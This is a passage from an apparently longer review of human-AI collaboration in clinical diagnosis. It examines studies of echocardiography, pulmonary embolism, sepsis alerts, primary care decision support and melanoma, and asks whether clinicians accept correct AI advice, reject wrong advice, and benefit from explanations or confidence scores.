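In a clinic, the clinician may have information about the patient that the model lacks, and the two may be assessing different things. Mahdavi and colleagues analyzed results for 854 people in PROTEUS, a randomized trial of EchoGo Pro, the AI product that Baillie's interviewees had used. EchoGo Pro interprets stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound recordings of the heart at rest and under exertion. Clinicians looked for parts of the heart wall that moved abnormally under stress, while the AI estimated whether a coronary artery was at least 70% narrowed. A clinician who saw abnormal movement caused by a milder narrowing could disagree with the AI without either being wrong.

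The clinicians and the AI agreed on 512 patients (60%) and disagreed on 113 (13%). The AI rejected another 222 scans because of poor image quality, and the clinician reached no conclusion on the remaining seven. Among patients for whom both gave an answer, they agreed on 82%. But random answers given at the same rates would agree for about 74% of patients, because both the clinicians and the AI gave mostly negative answers. Clinicians agreed with the AI on only 38 of the 74 patients it rated as high risk. They also found abnormal movement in 77 patients whom the AI rated as low risk.

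Disagreement was more common in patients already diagnosed with coronary disease (28%) than in the rest (16%). Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the AI performed worse on these patients because it had only the images, while clinicians also knew the patient's history. Alternatively, these patients may have had abnormal scans more often, and those were harder to agree on. The analysis did not compare the AI's or the clinicians' answers with a reference standard, so it cannot show whether the extra information made clinicians more accurate.

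A larger study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), examined AI software in routine use that searches CT scans for pulmonary embolism, the lung clot from the lupus case. An academic health system introduced it at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022, and the researchers had the AI's output for 53,880 scans. When the AI flags a clot, the software moves the scan up the radiologist's queue and shows an alert with the suspicious area highlighted. For the typical radiologist, almost every alert arrived after they had opened the scan.

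On average, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the scans that the AI flagged and found none in 97% of those it cleared. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret this as radiologists being more willing to accept the AI's all-clears than its flags. But only about one scan in ten shows a clot, so radiologists who ignored the AI would also agree with most of its all-clears. Radiologists disagreed with the AI almost equally often in both directions, rejecting about 940 flags and diagnosing about 850 clots that it had not flagged.

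Agreement also varied with how often radiologists hovered over the preview of the image that had triggered a flag. Those who hovered over about 26% of flags confirmed 91% of them. Those who hovered least (8%) and those who hovered most (45%) each confirmed about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who hovered least bypassed the AI, while those who hovered most examined its evidence critically. That would fit the behavior Lebovitz and colleagues observed, but hovering is a crude measure of attention. A radiologist can study the scan itself without hovering over the preview, and another may hover because they already doubt the flag.

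Later scans provide some evidence about whether the clinician or the model was right. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The published percentages imply that the two had disagreed about the first scan for only about 74 of these patients.

| First scan | Second scan: neither finds a clot | Both find a clot | Only the radiologist finds a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot (about 48 patients) | 54% | 15% | 31% |
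| Only the AI found a clot (about 26 patients) | 65% | 31% | 4% |

A clot can dissolve within a month, particularly with treatment, so a clean second scan does not prove that the first diagnosis was wrong. Even when the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of follow-up scans. In about eight patients, only the AI found a clot at first, but both found one later. The radiologist could have missed a clot on the first scan, or a new one could have formed. Doctors order repeat scans for patients who worry them, so the few patients who were rescanned may not resemble the rest.

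### Learning, deference or different cases

Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's flags in the first year after its introduction. The rate fell to about 12% by the second year and then roughly stabilized. Throughout, they disagreed with 2–3% of the AI's all-clears. The fall could mean that radiologists learned when the AI was right, that they became more deferential, or that the cases or the staff changed.

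The rejection rate alone does not show whether radiologists' decisions are improving. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of every 100 flags for clots are correct and 20 are false alarms. In the first year, radiologists reject 15 correct flags and 15 false alarms, so they make 20 errors: 15 missed clots and 5 accepted false alarms. The rejection rate could later fall from 30% to 12% for either of two reasons. If radiologists learn to recognize false alarms, they might reject 12 of them and no correct flags, and make only 8 errors. If they simply become more deferential, they might reject 8 correct flags and 4 false alarms, and make 24 errors.

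Changes in the setting could also have contributed. Five of the eight sites adopted the software at least ten months after the first three, so the mix of hospitals changed over time. Staff also changed, and the developer integrated the software better into the radiologists' viewing system. A larger share of emergency patients is a less likely explanation, because the fall also appeared when Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at emergency scans alone. They add that fear of liability for a missed clot may have encouraged radiologists to confirm flags.

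The AI flagged about 10.7% of scans. If it kept flagging the same share while radiologists went from rejecting 30% of flags to rejecting 12%, the share of scans with a diagnosed clot should have risen by about 2 percentage points. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no clear change in that share. One possible explanation is that the AI raised fewer false alarms over time, so radiologists had less to reject. But the monthly share varied between 7% and 14%, enough to hide a 2-point rise.

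The radiologists who disagreed most in any given year (the 95th percentile) followed a different course, rejecting about 65% of flags at first, 30% by year two and about 50% by year five. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that these radiologists may have deferred too much for a while and then recovered their independence. Chance is also a plausible explanation. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month and so saw about seven flags a year, which means that rejecting one more or one fewer would change the rate by 14 points.

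The hospitals could get a better idea of whether radiologists are learning by having independent experts reread a sample of flags from each year, including those that radiologists accepted. If radiologists are learning, they should reject fewer correct flags without accepting more false ones.

### Why acceptance is high in some studies and low in others

The figures vary partly because researchers count different cases. The 79% in the ear study covers only cases where the clinician had first given a different answer. The 84% in the embolism study covers all flags, including those for clots the radiologist would have found without help. If radiologists found the clot on their own in 70% of flagged cases and accepted half of the remaining flags, they would confirm 85% of all flags. The radiologists in the embolism study could therefore have been much less willing to change their minds than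 the ear doctors were.

The accuracy gap between model and clinician probably explains another part. The AI in the ear study was 16 to 41 percentage points more accurate than the clinicians and was right in about nine in ten disagreements. In the pooled experiments, where people accepted only 34% of correct opposing advice, models were right in about 62% of disagreements. Nobody told the ear doctors which of their answers were correct, so they could not have measured this gap, but a resident who found the choice difficult may have sensed that the AI was better at it.

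Clinicians' responses also depend on the task. In the ear study, the clinician and the AI saw the same still photograph, so the clinician had no extra information to justify overruling the AI. Cardiologists, by contrast, know the patient's history and can watch the patient during the stress test. Their software also rejected a quarter of scans, including some that they could read themselves. Clinicians told Baillie and colleagues that this made them doubt the software's value.

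Higher stakes can make clinicians either more or less willing to accept a model's advice. The ear doctors risked nothing by accepting it, since no patient's treatment depended on it, and the median reading took three seconds. More than 30% of patients with an untreated pulmonary embolism die, so clinicians have a strong reason to take a flag seriously. In stress echocardiography, some surveyed cardiologists worried that following the AI would lead to unnecessary treatment. Clinicians may therefore accept a warning in one specialty and resist it in another, depending on whether a missed diagnosis or unnecessary treatment seems worse. The studies differ in all of these respects at once, so none of them can show how much each one contributes.

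Seniority has no consistent effect across the studies either. In the ear study, the professors accepted less advice than the residents. In the embolism study, radiologists with at least 21 years since medical school confirmed 81% of flags and those with six to ten years confirmed 87%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Seniority may matter mainly where it makes clinicians much more accurate, which gives them better grounds for rejecting advice.

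In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The experienced ones typically made their own decision first, then used AI to check it. They feared that beginners would rely on it too heavily and miss its mistakes. But in the ear study, where the AI was rarely wrong, the junior residents made 40 errors after rejecting its answer and only 9 after accepting it.

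## Who judges first, and when the system should speak up

The experienced melanoma clinicians whom Partridge and colleagues interviewed made their own decision before they looked at the AI's. Working in that order lets a clinician see when the two disagree. But if the model's output is on the screen when a radiologist opens a scan, the radiologist never forms an independent judgment. The output might help the radiologist catch a clot they would have missed, or it might lead them to misread a scan they would have read correctly on their own. Either way, the record shows only that the radiologist and the model agreed, so nobody can tell afterwards that they would otherwise have disagreed.

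Without initial judgments, the hospital also cannot sort cases into the four outcomes described earlier, so it cannot measure how often its staff accept correct advice or reject wrong advice.

### Three ways to order the opinions

In a model-first design, the clinician sees the case and the model's output together and makes one decision. In a clinician-first design, the clinician records a judgment, then sees the model's output and keeps or revises that judgment. With a silent model, the clinician also works first, but the software checks the clinician's entries in the background and shows an alert only if the model's output conflicts with them or indicates a danger to the patient.

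| Design | Is there an initial judgment on record? | Time | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | No | One pass through each case | None, but the clinician has to deal with wrong flags |
| Clinician first, then revision | Yes, for every case | A second look at every case, even when both agree | One per case |
| Silent model | Yes, if the software saves what the clinician entered before an alert | A second look only after an alert | Depends on how often the model disagrees and how many alerts are false |

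The silent model looks like the most efficient option, since it takes none of the clinician's time when the two agree. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) offers some support for this. In a large experiment, people made better decisions when an algorithm advised them only where it was likely to help than when it advised them every time. But a silent model cannot help if it makes the same mistake as the clinician, and the clinician may take its silence for approval.

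A supervisor can also reveal a disagreement between a trainee and the AI without special software. Heslin (2026), in *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, suggests first asking the trainee to explain their own recommendation, then asking them where the AI's differs. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves trainees' decisions.

### What happens when the clinician goes first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two designs in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 abnormalities each image showed. An AI tool gave each abnormality a confidence score, and a red flag if the score was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start. The other eight entered their own findings before revealing the AI's, and could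 then change their answers. The reference standard was the opinion of 10 to 13 radiologists who had read the same images earlier.

When the AI flagged an abnormality, model-first radiologists reported it 71% of the time and clinician-first radiologists 65% of the time. The difference was clearest around the 60% threshold, where a small change in the score determined whether a flag appeared.

| AI's confidence score | Flag shown? | Model-first radiologists reported the abnormality | Clinician-first radiologists reported the abnormality |
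|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

The clinician-first radiologists hardly ever changed their answers, so most of their 15-point rise must come from differences between the abnormalities. The model-first group's rise was 28 points, and the extra 13 points are a rough measure of the flag's influence. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which the first opinion people see pulls their later judgment toward it.

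The clinician-first design preserved the radiologists' independent judgment, but they seem to have anchored on their own opinions instead. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's, and their final answers still differed on 11% of findings. Since the AI was right on 94% of all findings and these radiologists on 90%, the AI must have been right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements.

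Overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at 91% for model first and 90% for clinician first. These percentages are a crude measure, because abnormalities were so rare that a radiologist who reported none would have scored 93%. Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at the findings radiologists were least likely to disagree about. When the AI was right about these, the model-first group was right 96% of the time and the clinician-first group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the model-first group was right 62% of the time and the clinician-first group 66%. The order seems to have affected how much of the AI's advice the radiologists took more than how well they could tell good advice from bad.

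Going first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image, though individuals varied too much for the experiment to detect a small difference. But the clinician-first group felt less strongly that the AI had sped up their work, rating this 2.5 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the model-first group. The two groups wanted a colleague's opinion about equally often overall, but the clinician-first group wanted one less often when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a critical abnormality that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% in the model-first group.

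These results only suggest what might happen in a hospital, because the study had so few radiologists, one image per dog and no medical histories. *From Tool to Teammate* tested both orders, with either the physician or a language model judging first.

People who commit to an answer first sometimes revise it readily. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In each of 660 patient visits, a health worker examined the patient, wrote a care plan, and then revised it after receiving comments from a language model. The health workers changed their diagnoses in 41% of plans and their prescriptions in 54%. They had less training than the radiologists, and they received specific written suggestions instead of scores. Either difference could explain why they were more willing to revise.

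Physicians saw little or no improvement in the revised plans. A physician examined and treated every patient separately, then compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which one the model had influenced. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They chose recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's only slightly more often than if they had chosen at random. Abaluck and colleagues needed the first drafts to see how poorly the health workers separated good suggestions from bad ones.

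### Advice that arrives too late

In an emergency, whether the clinician or the AI judges first may depend on which is faster. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI advice on written trauma cases in which the patient might need a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The recommendation appeared partway through each case, and many participants did not wait for it. The recommendation was wrong, deliberately or not, in 102 decisions. In 31 of these, the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. In another 58, the participant had already chosen an answer when it appeared. Participants then changed only three of those 58 answers, two for the worse and one for the better.

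Wrong advice therefore did little harm when it came late. Correct recommendations led participants to change a wrong answer to a right one 15 times, but in 88 decisions the participant already had the right answer when the recommendation appeared. A trauma team might gain more from earlier advice, though the team would have less chance to form its own view.

### A silent model in Nairobi's clinics

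Most patients at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2024 Penda gave these officers a button that requested feedback from a language model, but they used it in only about 60% of visits. In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with AI Consult, which runs without a request (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

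When a clinician moves on from a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

- **Green** means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a checkmark.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a serious safety concern. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

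If the clinician changes the decision, the model checks it again.

Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward changing it. Penda made missing vital signs a red alert because clinicians can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Gaps in the patient's history set off so many red alerts in early tests that Penda relaxed that rule. The green checkmark was useful because without it, clinicians waited to see whether a warning would appear.

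To evaluate the tool, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to it. For the rest, the model ran in shadow mode, recording the alerts it would have issued without showing them to anyone. The evaluation covered almost 40,000 visits, and independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

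The software achieved this only with active support from Penda. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4% (interval −3% to 11%). Clinicians with the tool ended 35–40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same rate as clinicians who never saw the alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

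The share of visits in which the model's first check produced a red result also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the model wouldn't flag, which would lower the rate without necessarily improving care. Even at the lower rate, the tool interrupted more than a third of visits.

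The colors did track diagnostic errors, which reviewers found in 46% of visits whose last diagnosis check was red, 35% of those that ended yellow and 21% of those that ended green. By the reviewers' ratings, a clinician who treats green as proof of a correct diagnosis will be wrong in about one in five of those visits. But the ratings are uncertain, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

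### Better notes and unchanged outcomes

The evidence that AI Consult made patients healthier is much weaker than the evidence that it reduced the errors found in visit records. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

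In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

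| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Median consultation time | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results can differ in direction because the two groups' patients were distributed very differently across clinics and clinicians. At one clinic, for example, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. The result is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

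Independent physicians did rate the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult higher than those of clinicians without it. In the Nigerian study, academic physicians who only read the records also preferred the plans revised with a language model, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no difference. Such ratings call for caution, because a model can prompt a clinician to write a more complete and consistent note without improving the care. The Kenyan patients may also have had little room to benefit, since about 98% in each group had no treatment failure.

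The trial also suggests that clinicians missed some of the tool's value. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their choice justified in only 28% of cases. Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to act on the alerts, so it better reflects what happens when a clinic only switches the software on.

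### Confirming or dismissing a sepsis alert

An alert about sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is more urgent. TREWS, a Johns Hopkins system, monitors patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts the clinician. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a version that waits for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, a change clinicians had requested. The clinician opens the system's page and records whether they confirm sepsis.

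Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and issued 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 encounters. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, though only 53% within an hour, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The system detected 82% of sepsis cases.

Patients did better when clinicians confirmed an alert quickly. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, reports that confirmation within three hours was associated with an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1). The reported relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies death rates of roughly 14.3% with confirmation within three hours and 17.6% without it. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that patients whose clinicians responded promptly also received antibiotics 1.85 hours earlier,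 and it credits TREWS for both improvements.

The evidence does not support that strong a claim, because the study compared patients who received prompt and slow responses without assigning the responses at random. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed wards, where patients also receive better care in other ways. They may also confirm sepsis faster when the signs are obvious, and those patients could have better or worse prospects than the rest. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but unmeasured differences could still have affected the results.

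Randomized evidence on sepsis alerts comes from a different system. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial at one center in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the usual-care group. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it does not show that TREWS saves lives.

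### How false alarms hide correct alerts

Clinicians' response to an alert depends partly on the alerts they have seen before. If they check ten in a row and find nothing wrong, they have good reason to expect the same of the next one. They start to close alerts without reading them, and so miss the correct ones too. In the terms used earlier, their response bias shifts towards rejection, and they cannot apply their discrimination to alerts they don't read.

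*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports on a test of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records. Across 38,455 hospitalizations, the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Staff would have to check about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis, compared with fewer than three for TREWS. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

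Making a model less sensitive can therefore help staff find more sick patients. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. At a low threshold, the model flags 45 of them along with 255 other patients. Staff are tired of false alarms and investigate only one alert in five, so they find about 9 patients with sepsis. At a higher threshold, the model flags 35 patients with sepsis and 50 others. Staff now investigate four alerts in five and find about 28 patients with sepsis. These response rates are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own before choosing a threshold.

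Correct alerts can also be useless if they arrive after the clinician has reached the same conclusion. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model had apparently learned to recognize what clinicians do when they are worried, and alerts from such a model will often only confirm what its users already suspect.

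Clinicians also dismiss alerts for reasons other than false alarms. Heslin notes that they override warnings about drug doses and interactions because the warnings disrupt their work or seem irrelevant to the patient. To find out whether the problem lies with the alerts or with how staff respond to them, a hospital could first run the model in shadow mode (with its alerts hidden from clinicians), as Penda did, and check how many of the alerts would have been correct.

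### Losing the skill to judge alone

Letting the clinician judge first helps only if the clinician can still judge well without AI. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues raised the possibility that routine use of AI erodes this ability. During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark possible polyps on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before the centers introduced the software and the three months after.

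*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 such procedures afterwards. The 95% interval for the 6-point drop was 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and differences in patients or season could have contributed to the drop.

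*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
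| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting point. But some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, and the group had on average about 17 more months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline, but that study has the same problem.

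The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them again, while the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients and working without it for others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That recovery would not help a hospital with a clinician-first design, because its staff would use AI every day and still have to make every initial judgment alone. The hospital could watch for a decline by comparing those recorded judgments with later biopsies or other evidence. It would also have to consider whether clinicians who know the AI will check their work have begun to put less effort into the first look.

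## Whether explanations and confidence scores help clinicians judge advice

Recording a clinician's initial judgment reveals a disagreement but does not show who is right. To help clinicians decide, developers add aids such as heat maps, written explanations or confidence scores to the model's answer. An aid resolves disagreements well only if it raises acceptance of correct advice more than acceptance of incorrect advice. In the terms used earlier, it must improve discrimination, not just shift response bias.

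Suppose again that only the model is right for 20 patients and only the clinician is right for 10. An aid that makes the clinician 20 percentage points more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice corrects four more diagnoses but introduces two more errors. Accuracy rises, but the hospital could have achieved the same by telling clinicians to follow the model more often. An aid that made clinicians more likely to accept only correct advice would correct the same four diagnoses without introducing errors.

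### How each aid should work

| Aid | What the clinician sees | How it could expose wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The image, with color over the areas that most affected the model's answer | The color covers a pen mark instead of the lesion |
| Feature contributions | How much each patient characteristic raised or lowered the prediction | The prediction depends on an outdated blood result |
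| Similar past cases | Images of other patients with the suggested diagnosis | The patient's image does not resemble them |
| Written rationale | Reasons for the diagnosis, in sentences | A reason contradicts the patient's record |
| Confidence score | A percentage | The percentage is low |
| Forced reflection | A step to complete before accepting the advice, such as entering a diagnosis | The clinician notices a finding that the advice does not fit |

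Image-based explanations are the most common kind in skin cancer research. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found them in 17 of 26 papers.

A heat map shows which part of an image affected the model's answer, but not whether the answer is right. If the color covers the lesion, a clinician may feel reassured even though the model has mistaken a harmless mole for a melanoma. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether visual explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and the explanations did not remove the harm.

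A 2023 pilot study, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gave radiologists false AI alarms on eight chest X-rays. Without AI, the radiologists wrongly called these X-rays abnormal 51% of the time. They did so 86% of the time when they saw only the false alarm, and 80.5% of the time when a box also marked the suspicious area. The difference between 86% and 80.5% could be due to chance.

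### True and false conflicts in melanoma diagnosis

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a model that tells melanomas from harmless moles and explains its answers with text and marked regions. Clinicians diagnosed the same lesions three times, at least two weeks apart: without AI, with the model's advice alone, and with advice plus explanations. They were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when the advice came with explanations. More trust is useful only if clinicians trust the right advice, so Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler responded with a comment on the kinds of error the clinicians had made.

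They call a disagreement a true conflict when the model is right and the clinician is wrong, and a false conflict when the reverse holds. Errors in true conflicts are therefore underreliance, and errors in false conflicts are overreliance.

*Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024), from the study team, gives counts for the disagreements in the phase with explanations, which covered 109 clinicians and 1,508 diagnoses.

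| | Clinician switched | Clinician kept the initial diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| True conflicts (359) | 199, now right | 160, still wrong |
| False conflicts (146) | 64, now wrong | 82, still right |

With the model's advice alone, 170 of the 359 true conflicts ended in error, compared with 160 when explanations were added. Acceptance of correct opposing advice rose from about 53% to 55%. Wies and colleagues conclude that explanations could prevent the 10 additional errors made without them.

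Clinicians with explanations also accepted 44% of the wrong opposing advice. The explanations therefore helped overall only if clinicians had accepted the model's advice without explanations in at least 60 of the 146 false conflicts. If they had accepted it in fewer, acceptance of wrong advice rose by more than acceptance of correct advice.

Ten cases are also few compared with the ordinary variation in these clinicians' answers. In 58 of the 853 cases (7%) where the clinician and the model were both right at first, the clinician later switched to the wrong diagnosis. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations might have caused this. The clinicians may also simply have read the same image differently weeks later, as the ear doctors seem to have done.

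Rosenbacke and colleagues also argued that the best clinicians lose accuracy when they use AI. Wies and colleagues confirmed this: the 15 clinicians who had beaten the model made 26 errors in 205 diagnoses without AI and 38 with it. But each clinician judged only about 14 lesions, so some of the 15 had probably been lucky in the first round and would have done worse in a second round with or without AI. Similarly, some of the 20 weakest clinicians had probably been unlucky, which would explain part of their drop from 145 errors to 99 in 272 diagnoses. Even with AI, this group kept the wrong diagnosis in half of their true conflicts, so Wies and colleagues rejected the claim that AI had eliminated such errors among them.

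A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found that explanations raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) by 2.8 points compared with AI advice alone. Disagreement with the AI increased the dermatologists' mental effort. The gain is encouraging, but balanced accuracy can rise without any improvement in discrimination.

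### Written explanations for physicians and lay people

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) warns that explanations may sometimes do more harm than good. It bases this warning on *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Participants saw an AI's diagnosis of a skin image with a confidence score, a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

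The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right about 10 of the 12.

| Aid | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

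Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They still produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the confidence score, because the AI was right on five images out of six. If these effects stayed the same, the confidence score would become the better aid once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

People began with about 70% of their answers right, so they had more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. The large loss on the right of the table therefore does not prove that they became worse at judging advice. If that 70% applied to both kinds of image, people accepted about 29% of correct opposing advice and 21% of wrong opposing advice with the confidence score, compared with about 45% and 30% with written explanations. On this rough calculation, $d'$ was about 0.25 with the score and 0.4 with written explanations,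 so written explanations mostly made people more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong.

This result is less surprising given how the study produced its explanations. A separate image model chose the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it. When the image model mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's features as signs of melanoma. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

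The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease themselves, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the confidence score and by 17.7 with written explanations, but the difference between these two gains could be due to chance. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them.

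This is weaker evidence of protection than it appears, because physicians who are right about one time in nine have few correct answers to lose. They could also replace their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis without changing their accuracy. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that a larger share deferred to the AI. But they classed participants as deferential if they misdiagnosed every image the AI got wrong, and a physician who could not diagnose those images would meet that criterion without deferring to the AI.

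Written explanations did help physicians judge how likely their own answers were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows when an answer may be wrong can order a test or ask a colleague before acting on it.

### Evidence to check

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tried replacing the AI's rationale with evidence that physicians could check. In two-factor retrieval, the AI suggests a diagnosis and shows four X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of it. This puts two checks on the advice, since the system has to retrieve suitable images and the physician has to recognize the same disease in the patient's X-ray.

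Sixty-nine physicians each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right only two-thirds of the time.

| What the physician saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and example X-rays | 69% | 27% |

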